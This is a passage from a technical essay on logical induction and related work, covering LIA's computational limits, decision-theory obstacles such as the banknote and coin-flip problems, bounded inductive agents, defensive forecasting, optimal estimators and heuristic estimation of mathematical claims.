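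It may still be possible to calculate a limit on how long LIA can keep making the same mistake about a particular list of sentences. If the deductive process settles every claim on the list within a known number of days, this limit follows from the limit on a trader's winnings. With the paper's weights, it would usually be absurdly large.

### Why no particular day comes with a guarantee

As noted earlier, changing finitely many days' prices never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this "closure under finite perturbations" and prove it by adapting a trader that exploits one version of the market to exploit the other.

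If someone changes all the prices before day 1,000, the trader's later orders might still depend on those prices. For example, it might buy as many shares each day as φ cost in dollars on day 1. The adapted trader therefore replaces every reference to a changed price with the original price, written into its formulas as a fixed number. From day 1,000 on, it places the same orders as the original trader, so their results differ only because of their first 999 days of trading, and by no more than some fixed sum. If one has limited losses and unlimited gains, the other does too.

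A market that prices every sentence at 50 cents until day 10³⁰ and uses LIA's prices after that is still a logical inductor. A pocket calculator could run this market for as long as the universe has existed, but the prices over that time would be useless because they would be the same for every sentence.

No finite record of prices can show whether a program is a logical inductor, because a program with a good record might price everything at 50 cents from the next day on, and one with a bad record might switch to LIA's prices. Someone who wants useful probabilities this year needs to know that the early prices are good, and satisfying the criterion doesn't guarantee this. LIA's early prices may be better than pricing everything at 50 cents, but the theorems don't prove it.

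### What people can program

Every step of LIA is mechanical, so a programmer can implement it, and Alex Flint has done so. In the announcement *Alex Flint on "A software engineer's perspective on logical induction"*, he describes a talk that would re-explain the theory "as a practical alternative to probability".

"Practical" makes sense here as a contrast with logical omniscience, because a logical inductor can be slow to use what it has learned. For example, it may learn that two quantities are closely linked, then learn the value of one, and still take time to adjust its probabilities for the other.

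Code can show how the parts fit together, but it doesn't avoid the computational demands described above. A demonstration with five sentences and a few hand-written traders is feasible, because a fast program can search every combination of whole-cent prices in about ten seconds per market day. The same search for ten sentences takes thousands of years. A market with only a few traders also lacks the guarantees, which depend on eventually including every efficient trader.

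### LIA as an ideal

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, and they describe LIA's running time as "abysmal". They argue that LIA should be compared with Solomonoff's predictor rather than with working tools such as belief propagation, an efficient method for calculating approximate probabilities in a network of related variables. No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor, but its method of combining many experts is common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hope that a market of traders will provide a similar method for handling uncertainty about logic.

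The comparison seems fair as far as computability goes, since LIA, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, is a program. It is less clear that the history supports their hope. People had good practical reasons to average several forecasts whether or not they knew Solomonoff's work, so the practice could have become common without coming from his ideal.

LIA compares less well with Solomonoff's predictor on speed of learning. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor's total expected squared error is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities. If that program has 100 bits, the total is at most about 35 over infinitely many predictions. With the paper's weights, LIA has no guarantee close to this for a trader of 100 bits. With the slower-shrinking weights and a trader that reinvests its winnings, the number of mistakes would also be roughly proportional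 to the length of the trader's program. The trader at position 10³⁰ that bought theorems at 90 cents would allow about 1,300 mistakes, counted from the day it started.

Whatever weights are chosen, a logical inductor may still have to wait any length of time for a proof, whereas Solomonoff's predictor receives each bit immediately after predicting it and can correct itself at once. A limit on the number of mistakes is therefore a limit on time for Solomonoff's predictor, but not for a logical inductor. The ideal is useful for showing that one reasoner can have certain properties together, but much less useful for working out how soon a reasoner with a fixed amount of computing power could have them.

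Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing the approach on a narrow subject, with a set of traders that run in constant or linear time. A standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps, would then be used to look for approximately stable prices. The researchers thought it plausible that such a market could learn to follow logical patterns, given enough insight and tweaking, but the idea was untested when they published the paper in 2016.

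## From beliefs to decisions

Even a fast logical inductor would only produce probabilities. Its user would still have to decide which questions deserve computing time and how to act on the probabilities.

### Choosing what to compute

Nobody can direct LIA to work on Goldbach's conjecture. Each day it runs the traders on its list and prices whatever sentences they trade. Garrabrant and colleagues say there is no obvious way to steer LIA towards a particular sentence, or towards others that might prove or refute it.

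In the passage about a remote digit of pi that Hacking quotes, Savage also asked whether the theory of probability could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and a dealer offers it for $1.20. At a probability of 10%, the ticket is worth $1 on average, so the reasoner should turn it down. If she computes the digit first, she has a 10% chance of finding a 7 and gaining $8.80, and otherwise she doesn't buy. Computing the digit is therefore worth 88 cents to her, so she should do it only if it costs less.

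Working out the 88 cents also takes time, so she could ask whether that was worth doing, and then whether that question was worth asking. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) avoid this regress by moving the choice to whoever designs the reasoner. The designer looks among the programs the machine can run for the one that does best in its environment, so the program itself doesn't have to calculate whether each step is worth the time. They point out that in 1971 Good had already distinguished perfect rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses.

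Garrabrant and colleagues suggest having a separate program with limited resources decide what to compute. It would consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are likely to bear on its question, and would sometimes choose to train the inductor further. They call these ideas purely speculative. Such a program would need a rough estimate of what another hour of computing would achieve. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this as a gap in the theory, which gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

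### Theories that arrive late

A reasoner who can't think about everything will think of some theories only after she has seen the facts they explain. The standard example is Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point of its orbit closest to the sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory.

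Bayes' theorem gives it no credit. If E is a fact she already knows, its probability is 1, so

Pr(theory given E) = Pr(theory and E) / Pr(E) = Pr(theory).

In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that had been known since 1859. A logically omniscient reasoner would not have needed to raise the theory's probability in 1915, because she would have already considered the theory in 1859, with all its consequences worked out, and raised its probability then. This is the problem of old evidence, which Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes as the problem of "new explanation" of common knowledge.

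Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem. Over time, a logical inductor gets better at recognizing patterns in what it has seen and uses them to set later prices. They think a strong solution would have to explain how to come up with new scientific theories, but LIA comes up with them by brute force, going through every efficient method of detecting patterns.

In LIA, the closest thing to a new theory is a trader that joins the firm late. Such a trader earns nothing for fitting old data, because its wealth depends only on trades made since it joined. Old evidence helps only if the trader's program searches the published theorems and bets on patterns that fit them. This seems a fair account of how a scientist uses old data, but it does not determine how much a good fit to the past should count before the first new bet pays off.

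### Actions that the agent never takes

An agent can use a logical inductor's prices to estimate the payoff of each available action, then take the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this obvious method can fail on a very easy problem.

Every day, a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoff if it takes the $5 note and its payoff if it takes the $10 note, and it takes whichever note has the higher estimate. Suppose that one day the prices are these:

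| Claim | Price |
|---|---|
| The program takes the $5 note | 99.9 cents |
| The program takes the $10 note | 0.1 cents |
| The program takes the $10 note and gains $10 | 0.001 cents |

Dividing the third price by the second gives an estimated 1% chance that the program gains $10 if it takes the $10 note. If the only other outcome is gaining nothing, the estimated payoff from taking that note is 10 cents. The estimate for the $5 note is correctly $5, so the program takes the $5 note.

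A bet on what happens *if* the program takes the $10 note is refunded if the program doesn't take it, like the conditional bets described earlier, so losses don't correct the mistake. Garrabrant imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $10 note would turn out to be worthless. The program therefore takes the $5 note, and the trader gets its money back and makes the same bet the next day. Traders who know better can bet against it, but their bets are refunded too.

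Arithmetic can prove that the second and third claims are equivalent, so a trader could also buy the third and sell the second. It would gain less than a tenth of a cent per pair, and the gap between the two prices can shrink so fast that the total gain stays limited. The criterion forces both prices towards zero, but the third claim's price can stay at 1% of the second's forever.

A reply to the post points out that the program would choose correctly in this example if the market respected the logical connectives and priced every sentence at $1 as soon as it had a proof, because it is easy to prove what a $10 note is worth. The difficulty remains for payoffs that nobody can prove in time and that the program has to learn from experience.

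### Exploring, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to make the program try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the program takes the $10 note whenever the price of "the program takes the $10 note" falls below some small threshold, such as 1 cent, and it treats the $5 note the same way. Conditional bets on the $10 note then sometimes take effect, and the trader that bet it was worthless loses money. The program learns to prefer the $10 note, and the fraction of days on which it takes $5 keeps returning to about 1% or less. Holding the price at 1 cent without ever taking the note wouldn't be enough, because a trader can lose a conditional bet only if the condition comes true.

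In every thousand decisions, an agent that explores 1% of the time takes about ten actions that it thinks are bad. This hardly matters when it is choosing between banknotes, but when the stakes are higher, one of those ten actions could be a disaster.

Garrabrant considers another cost more serious. An action that an agent takes as an experiment can have different consequences from the same action taken by choice, particularly if somebody is predicting the agent. Suppose that the program gets the note it takes plus a bonus of $1 for every percentage point of probability that its own market gives to its taking the $5 note:

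| The program's habit | Bonus | Total if it takes $5 | Total if it takes $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| Nearly always $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

The market can't predict which days will be experiments, so the bonus is the same whichever note the program takes that day. Whichever note the program usually takes, its experiments show that the $10 note pays $5 more. It therefore settles on the $10 note and gets about $11 a day, although a program that nearly always took the $5 note would get about $104.

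This is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choices that somebody has already predicted. Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent would do, and some would defend taking the $10 note because the bonus is fixed before the agent chooses. Garrabrant counts the result as a failure.

He describes a second obstacle that exploration doesn't address. A program sees the result of a fair coin flip before it chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and a powerful predictor doesn't see the result. If the coin lands heads, the program gets an extra $100, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 note on tails. The best plan is to take $5 on tails and $10 on heads, which pays $57.50 on average. But once the program has seen tails, no bonus is available, and once it has seen heads, it can't change what it would have done on tails. So it takes the $10 note either way and averages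 $10.

An updateless agent avoids this by choosing a plan with the beliefs it had before it saw the coin. Garrabrant knows of no way to do the same when the agent learns by computing, because a logical inductor's beliefs don't contain an earlier set of probabilities it could return to. Keeping a secret raises the same problem in ordinary life. A person with no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, so that refusing gives nothing away when she does have one.

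### Questions about impossible cases

If a program is certain to take the $5 note on some day, it can be proved in arithmetic that it does, by tracing the calculation. "What would it gain by taking the $10 note?" is then a question about something logically impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible question. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Soares and Fallenstein (2015) with pointing out that some deterministic decision-making programs rely on such questions. These programs compare what would follow from each of several outputs, although they can produce only one.

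Mathematicians regularly answer counterpossible questions. In 1993, a mathematician might have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular, a claim about another branch of number theory. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of the theorem in 1994. Since a contradiction implies everything, it is now equally correct to say that if the theorem were false, 1 would equal 2, but the older answer is still more sensible.

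Garrabrant and colleagues see some reason to expect a logical inductor to give sensible answers before a proof is found. Suppose the deductive process has published the link between Fermat's last theorem and elliptic curves, but not the theorem itself. Every plausible world in which the theorem is false contains a non-modular elliptic curve. If "the theorem is false" costs 10 cents and "the theorem is false and such a curve exists" costs 2 cents, a trader can sell the first, buy the second, and keep the 8-cent difference in every plausible world.

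This is not guaranteed to work. The trader can keep profiting only until the proof appears, and the criterion permits any finite run of mistakes. The limiting price of "the theorem is false" is zero, so dividing by it gives no answer. The banknote example shows that prices approaching zero can give a bad answer. The hope therefore seems reasonable for a conjecture whose price is well above zero, but not for an action the agent is nearly certain not to take.

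### Testing hypotheses that promise more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory of choice for an agent that faces an endless sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. The agent chooses one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory works without defining the rewards that the other options would have given. The agent aims only at the reward for the current problem and ignores any effect on later ones.

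In each round, the agent also estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and names a reward, which Oesterheld and colleagues call its promise. They then impose two requirements.

The agent must not overestimate. If *e*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward, the average

[(*e*₁ − *r*₁) + (*e*₂ − *r*₂) + ... + (*e*_T − *r*_T)] / *T*

must be at most zero in the limit of large *T*. Alone, this is a very weak requirement. An agent could take the worst option every time, as long as it expected a bad result.

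The agent must also have a reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get one, it must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds and adding up reward minus promise over those rounds. This sum is the hypothesis's record. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record must fall without limit over those rounds. An agent that meets both requirements for every hypothesis in some class is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for that class.

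In the banknote example, the $5 note gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 note gives 1. Suppose the agent keeps taking the $5 note and estimating 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 note and get 1" promises more in every round, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each test gives a reward of exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent has no reason to reject it. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Because the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which is possible only if it takes the $10 note nearly all the time.

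The same reasoning works for claims that look random. In each round, the agent chooses between a known sum and a ticket that pays the value, 0 or 1, of a very distant binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the rounds in which the agent tests this hypothesis are unrelated to the digits, the tickets pay 0.5 on average. That is more than promised, so the hypothesis's record grows and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent learns to take the ticket when the known sum is below 0.5 and the known sum when it is higher. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the agent need not do this from the start.

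If the agent ignored promises and followed whichever rule had earned the most in tests, it could choose a worse rule, because the rules may face different problems when the agent tests them. Suppose the agent can take any number on offer as its reward. If it tests "take the largest" only when every number is below 0.5, and a worse rule only when larger numbers are on offer, the worse rule will look better. Comparing each reward with a promise made for that problem avoids this bias without random testing.

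### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA exists for any class of hypotheses that a program can list and run. Their construction gives each hypothesis an account and holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer bid high.

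Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round, so that the agent never permanently rules out a hypothesis after a few bad results. Each hypothesis must get an unlimited amount in the long run, but the total that the agent hands out per round, averaged over the rounds so far, must shrink to zero. In the paper's example, hypothesis *i* gets an allowance of 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. No account goes below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total of the allowances. One can calculate this limit for any given round, whereas LIA's guarantees generally don't provide such a limit.

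A designer can trade this limit against the speed of testing. The figures below are not in the paper, but they follow from its construction. They show how long the tenth hypothesis might have to wait before it could bid the full 1, if it had never won before:

| Allowance | Longest wait for hypothesis 10 | Limit on average overestimation after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*n* × *i*²) | about 10⁴³ rounds | 0.00002 |
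| 1/(√*n* × *i*²) | about 2,600 rounds | 0.003 |

The agent's running time is close to the least possible. If each hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function *g*(*t*) in round *t*, the agent can run in time proportional to *g*(*t*) × *q*(*t*), where *q* must grow without limit but can do so as slowly as the designer likes. For example, *q*(*t*) could be log log *t*, which is still below 7 in round 10²⁰.

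The extra factor has to cover all the hypotheses in the auction, so an agent with such a small *q* would consider fewer than seven hypotheses in round 10²⁰. The theorem doesn't let an agent consult many hypotheses with little computation.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent needs some extra factor. If it ran in time proportional to *g*(*t*), one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because it would never choose the recommended option. The only exceptions are agents that almost always estimate 1 already or almost never have more than one option. The argument resembles the earlier one against a polynomial-time logical inductor, in which a trader calculated the market's prices in advance.

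### What the agent gains and gives up compared with LIA

| | LIA | The auction |
|---|---|---|
| Output each time | Prices for many sentences | One choice and one estimated reward |
| Work besides running the competitors | Checks of plausible worlds and a search for a fixed point | Finding the highest bid and updating accounts |
| Feedback | Whenever a proof appears | A reward in every round |
| Long-run guarantee | No efficient trader exploits the prices | Average reward at least as high as any payoff that an efficient hypothesis can guarantee |
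| Coherence | Yes, in the limit | Not guaranteed |

The auction needs far less computation, mainly because it doesn't have to find prices at which many orders balance or keep beliefs about different sentences consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some stronger version of their criterion would imply the coherence that logical inductors have. They also assume that the reward arrives immediately. In the example with pi, somebody has to compute the distant digit and give the reward before the next round, whereas a trader in LIA may wait any length of time for a proof.

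The guarantee on rewards replaces safety from Dutch books. If an efficient program can identify an option and a minimum amount that it always pays when the agent takes it, then the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least the average of those minimums. This holds even for problems designed to defeat the agent. In one, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent that took the better option would contradict itself, because it would know its own choice and then have a reason to make the other one. A BRIA finds that the second option pays nothing when chosen, and learns to take the first.

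Most theories of learning from rewards require an agent's average regret to shrink to zero, where regret is how much more reward other options would have given. In the problem just described, a deterministic agent can't achieve this, because the option it didn't take would always have given at least 0.5 more. An agent that chose at random, in a way nobody could predict, could achieve it. Garrabrant's exploring program relies on a similar kind of unpredictability.

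Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always choose at random, but they don't want a theory of rationality to require it. They add that low regret can mean low rewards. Let *p* be the probability that an agent picks option A, and suppose A gives a reward of 0.25 + *p*/2 while B gives *p*/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have given 1. An agent that always picks B has no regret but gets only 0.25, a third as much.

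The theory also has drawbacks. Like the exploring program, a BRIA has to try options that it expects to be bad, although only when a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate. These tests can become rare enough not to reduce the agent's average reward, but average reward is a measure suited to repeated decisions with limited stakes. The agent can lose at most 1 in any round, so the theory doesn't cover mistakes that end all further rounds. It also gives no guidance on a decision that the agent faces only once, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that we could not in practice use any theory to determine what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

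### Programs that predict one another

When two agents choose at the same time, each is part of the other's problem, so the self-reference of the earlier examples arises without anyone designing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing this game can settle on cooperating nearly all the time, even though each cares only about the current round.

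Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 1, a BRIA must test it, because that is more than cooperation gives. In the proof, the agents coordinate so that each tests such hypotheses only in rounds when the other is defecting. Every test then yields 0.2, and the hypothesis loses credibility. The same theorem allows every pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves, so it shows only that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely.

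*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, brings logical induction into a version of the game where the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program named FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this seems circular because each needs a proof about the other. Peano arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so Peano arithmetic proves that both cooperate. If arithmetic proves only true facts about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

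FairBot either finds a proof of its opponent's cooperation or doesn't, and a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may have to choose long before it could finish the search. Levine proposes logical induction for assigning a probability to "the opponent cooperates" in the meantime and revising it as proofs appear. He gives no theorem about how programs that act on such probabilities would play. Garrabrant had already argued that an exploring program of this kind would learn to defect against an opponent of similar power that was trying to imitate it. The program would try defecting on days the opponent couldn't predict, when the opponent was still cooperating, so defection would look like the better choice. As the program defected more often, the opponent would learn to expect it and defect as well.

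## Cheaper markets and estimators for mathematical claims

The auction among hypotheses saves computation by not keeping beliefs about different sentences consistent. Other researchers save computation by keeping a market but allowing fewer traders or simpler orders, or by dropping the market and looking for a good estimate of one quantity at a time.

### Fewer and weaker traders

Lowering the traders' time limit reduces the computation needed. If every trader gets *n*² steps on day *n*, simulating the first *n* traders takes about *n*³ steps, which is only a million on day 100. The market must still take longer than its traders so that they can't calculate its prices in advance, but *n*⁴ steps would be enough. Finding prices that suit all the traders is still hard, however, because even a quadratic-time trader can name many sentences in one order.

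The guarantees would also cover less. Provability induction, for example, would apply only to lists that a program can write within the lower limit. Some of the proofs in "Logical Induction" would need new traders, because the old ones recompute every earlier order. If the order on day *i* takes up to *i*² steps, recomputing the first *n* orders takes up to about *n*³/3 steps.

Using a fixed, finite list of traders reduces the computation much further. Suppose a market has 100 traders with a budget of $1 each and sets its prices against the unweighted sum of their orders. MarketMaker's rule keeps the traders' combined gain below $1 in any world. Since the other 99 traders can lose at most $99 between them, no trader ever gains more than $100. A trader that buys one theorem at a time for 90 cents or less gains at least 10 cents on each, so it can make at most about 1,000 such purchases. The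 hundredth trader on LIA's list could make about 10³² under the paper's weights.

A theorem about logical inductors survives for this market if the traders in its proof are on the list. Many proofs need infinitely many traders, so a finite list keeps only part of the result:

| Property | One trader on the list | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Buys φ below 45 cents, sells above 55 | φ stops swinging between 40 and 60 cents, but may swing between 46 and 54 forever |
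| Provability induction | Buys theorems from one list at 90 cents or less | Late prices on that list stay above 90 cents, but may never approach $1 |
| Coherence | Trades φ and "not φ" when their prices don't add up to $1 | A gap of 10 cents occurs at most about 10,000 times |
| Non-dogmatism | Buys φ at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | φ never falls below about 4 × 10⁻³¹ unless the theory refutes it |

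These limits follow from the $100 cap and are not in the paper. The market is not a logical inductor, because efficient traders outside the list may exploit it. It still has to check budgets against plausible worlds and find prices for all its sentences at once.

### Defensive forecasting

Finding prices is easy if the market prices one claim at a time and each answer is revealed before the next claim is priced. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer studied this case in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). In each round, a bettor announces a continuous function S(*p*), the number of shares it will buy at price *p*. The forecaster then chooses *p*, and the outcome *y* is revealed as 1 or 0. The bettor gains S(*p*) × (*y* − *p*). This is MarketMaker's task with a single sentence, and setting *p* at a fixed point keeps the gain at or below zero. The forecaster can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the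 interval from 0 to 1, which takes 20 halvings to get within a millionth of a dollar.

The same trick works against many traders at once. Let *f*ₖ(*p*) be trader *k*'s order, which is always between −1 and 1, and let *G*ₖ be its total gain so far. The forecaster defends herself against an imaginary bettor that copies each trader in proportion to its past gains:

S(*p*) = *G*₁*f*₁(*p*) + ... + *G*ₘ*f*ₘ(*p*).

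After the round, the sum of the squared gains has changed by

2 × S(*p*) × (*y* − *p*) + (*f*₁(*p*)² + ... + *f*ₘ(*p*)²) × (*y* − *p*)².

The first term is never positive, and the second is at most *m*. After *N* claims, the squared gains add up to at most *mN*, so no trader has gained or lost more than √(*mN*) dollars. With 100 traders and a million claims, that limit is $10,000, or one cent per claim. Vovk and colleagues' own version also covers certain infinite families of smooth bettors.

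Calibration follows from a suitable choice of traders. Suppose one trader buys a full share when the price is 80 cents, and less as the price moves away from 80, down to nothing at 79 or 81 cents. If it buys 100,000 shares over the million claims, the average price it paid differs by at most 10 cents from the proportion of its shares that paid out. After a hundred million claims, with ten million shares bought, the difference is at most 1 cent. A logical inductor has no such guaranteed bound for any particular number of claims.

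However, the forecaster needs to learn the answers promptly. If a claim's proof takes a billion days to appear, she can't update the traders' gains in the meantime, and the method doesn't specify how to price the next claim. Her prices for φ and "not φ" also don't have to add up to $1 before she learns which is true.

### Models that leave things out

A Bayesian forecaster needs hypotheses that give a probability to every possible observation. Suppose every second bit in an endless sequence copies the one before it, and the other bits follow no describable pattern. If none of the forecaster's hypotheses gets the patternless bits right, Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee that she will learn the copying rule.

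Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) lets a hypothesis cover only part of the sequence. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions, here all those under which the copying rule holds. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of such models, there is a forecasting method whose forecasts get closer and closer to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. The forecaster therefore learns that every second bit will be a copy, whatever she believes about the others.

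The construction resembles LIA. Bettors can profit if the forecasts stray from a model, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are forecasts from which the combined bettors can't expect to gain. The theorem's measure of closeness gives little weight to the distant future, so the forecasts become accurate about the next stretch of bits but may not match the model on everything after it.

This extends defensive forecasting to many observations and many partial theories at once, but it reduces only what each hypothesis must contain. The theorem sets no limit on the computing time or on how many days the forecaster takes to learn the rule. To use it for mathematics, someone would also have to turn the logical relations between claims into models of a sequence of answers.

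### Average error over many questions

Kosoy and Alex Appel, who proved the result about unchanging price lists, took a different approach in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They judge a program by its average error over random questions. For example, someone could multiply two random primes of equal length and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3. That person knows the answer, but nobody knows a fast way to recover it from a long product. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so a sensible estimate is 25%.

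Let *f*(*x*) be the right answer to question *x*, written as 1 or 0. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

average of (P(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² ≤ average of (Q(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² + *error*,

where the averages are over random questions of a given size and the error shrinks to zero, in a suitably averaged sense, as the size grows.

P's optimality has a consequence much like the unbiasedness theorem. Suppose an efficient program could pick out a group containing a fifth of the questions, and P's estimates for that group were 10 percentage points too low on average. Another efficient program could copy P's estimates and add 0.1 to those in the group, which would lower the average squared error over all questions by 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. If P is optimal, no efficient program can keep such an advantage as the questions get longer, so none can keep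 finding such a group.

Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist in two situations. In the first, the estimator receives a short piece of advice that can depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. The advice can specify the best short program for questions of that size. In the second, a program can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, as with the two primes. The estimator can then test many short programs on these examples and use the one that does best.

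The argument that a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time doesn't apply here, because each estimator handles one family of questions, and those questions can't refer to the estimator's answers. But this approach helps little with Goldbach's conjecture, which doesn't come from any obvious random source. Even for the products of primes, a program could be very wrong about a particular question and still have a low average error. The definition also doesn't include a way for the estimator to revise an answer when somebody publishes a relevant theorem.

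### A market for claims that no proof may settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh keep the market but replace the deductive process with a game. They start with claims that a finite calculation can check, such as "17 ≥ 18". Adding "there exists" in front of such a claim makes a new claim that a search can verify if it is true, and adding "for every" makes one that a search can refute if it is false. If a claim has both, there may be no search that can verify it if it is true or refute it if it is false.

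Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use Tarski's theorem to show that no computable payout rule can converge to the truth for all arithmetical claims. For example, a market might price claims on day *t* by looking only at numbers up to *t*. The false claim "there is a number *x* that is at least as large as every number *y*" would then look true every day, because *x* = *t* passes the test.

In their market, a ticket gives its owner the right to play as the Verifier of a claim. If the claim begins "there exists", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers, and the claim is reduced to whether at least one of them works. If it begins "for every", an opponent called the Falsifier names the set, and the claim is reduced to whether all of them work. When only a calculation remains, its result decides which player gets $1. In the example, if the Verifier names 17, the Falsifier can name 18 and win, because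 17 is smaller than 18.

Prices are much easier to find than in LIA. A trader submits a separate schedule of orders for each sentence and may not buy more as that sentence's price rises. The market can therefore find each price separately by repeatedly halving an interval. For 20 sentences, finding prices to within a millionth of a dollar takes about 400 trials, whereas LIA had to search 10⁴⁰ lists of whole-cent prices. However, a trader can no longer make its order for φ depend on today's price of "not not φ" and has to guess that price. The schedules may also jump from buying to selling without passing through zero, in which case the market can fill only part of an order.

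Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every price converges. They also state that a claim's price approaches $1 if some program can win as Verifier against every program that plays as Falsifier. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every *n*, there is a pair of twin primes above *n*. If it is true, a program can always win as Verifier by searching upwards from the largest number that the Falsifier names. Even if arithmetic can't prove the conjecture, the price would then approach $1, whereas a logical inductor's price would settle below $1.

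This second theorem seems too strong. The same reasoning applies to the claim that a given program halts on every input. If the claim is true, the Verifier can run the program on whatever inputs the Falsifier names and report when it halts. If it is false, the Falsifier can name an input on which the program runs forever, so the price should approach zero. The market's prices would then converge to the right answer for every such claim, but logicians have proved that no computable sequence of guesses can do that. The reasoning probably fails because players may pass while they work out their moves, so a Falsifier who is bound to lose can pass forever and the Verifier's ticket never pays. The market needs some limit on passing or a weaker guarantee.

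Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open what the prices converge to when neither side has a winning program. They also suggest measuring the strength of a formal theory by the most money a trader could make by following it. This would address their complaint that LIA takes its theory as given.

### Treating unrelated facts as independent

When mathematicians can't calculate a quantity, they often estimate it by assuming that facts with no known connection are independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether a program could do this by fixed rules. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to predict the behavior of AI systems.

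They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity *X* and a set of arguments π₁, ..., πₙ and returns a best guess, written

Ẽ(*X*, π₁, ..., πₙ).

A heuristic estimator returns a default guess when it has no arguments. It always gives an answer, which later arguments can overturn, whereas a proof checker gives none until it receives a proof. The estimator can estimate the probability of a claim by estimating a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the arguments provide no reason to think that two quantities *X* and *Y* are related, its guess for *XY* should be the product of its guesses for *X* and *Y*.

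The density of the primes is a good example. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime *p* divides about one number in *p*. Suppose these events are independent, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a number near *x* is prime. Then *q*(*x*) is the product of (1 − 1/*p*) over all primes *p* below *x*. Moving from *x* to *x* + 1 adds another factor, 1 − 1/*x*, if *x* is prime, which has probability *q*(*x*). On average,

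*q*(*x* + 1) ≈ *q*(*x*) × (1 − *q*(*x*)/*x*), so 1/*q*(*x* + 1) ≈ 1/*q*(*x*) + 1/*x*.

So 1/*q* grows by 1/*x* at each step. The sum of 1/*x* up to *N* is about ln *N*, the natural logarithm of *N*, so *q*(*N*) is about 1/ln *N*. Near one million, about one number in 14 should therefore be prime. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, confirms this answer. But the assumption behind it is not quite right, since the product of the factors for the actual primes is only about 0.56/ln *N*.

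If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" each have probability 1/ln *N* and are independent, both hold with probability 1/(ln *N*)². There should then be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs of twin primes below *N*.

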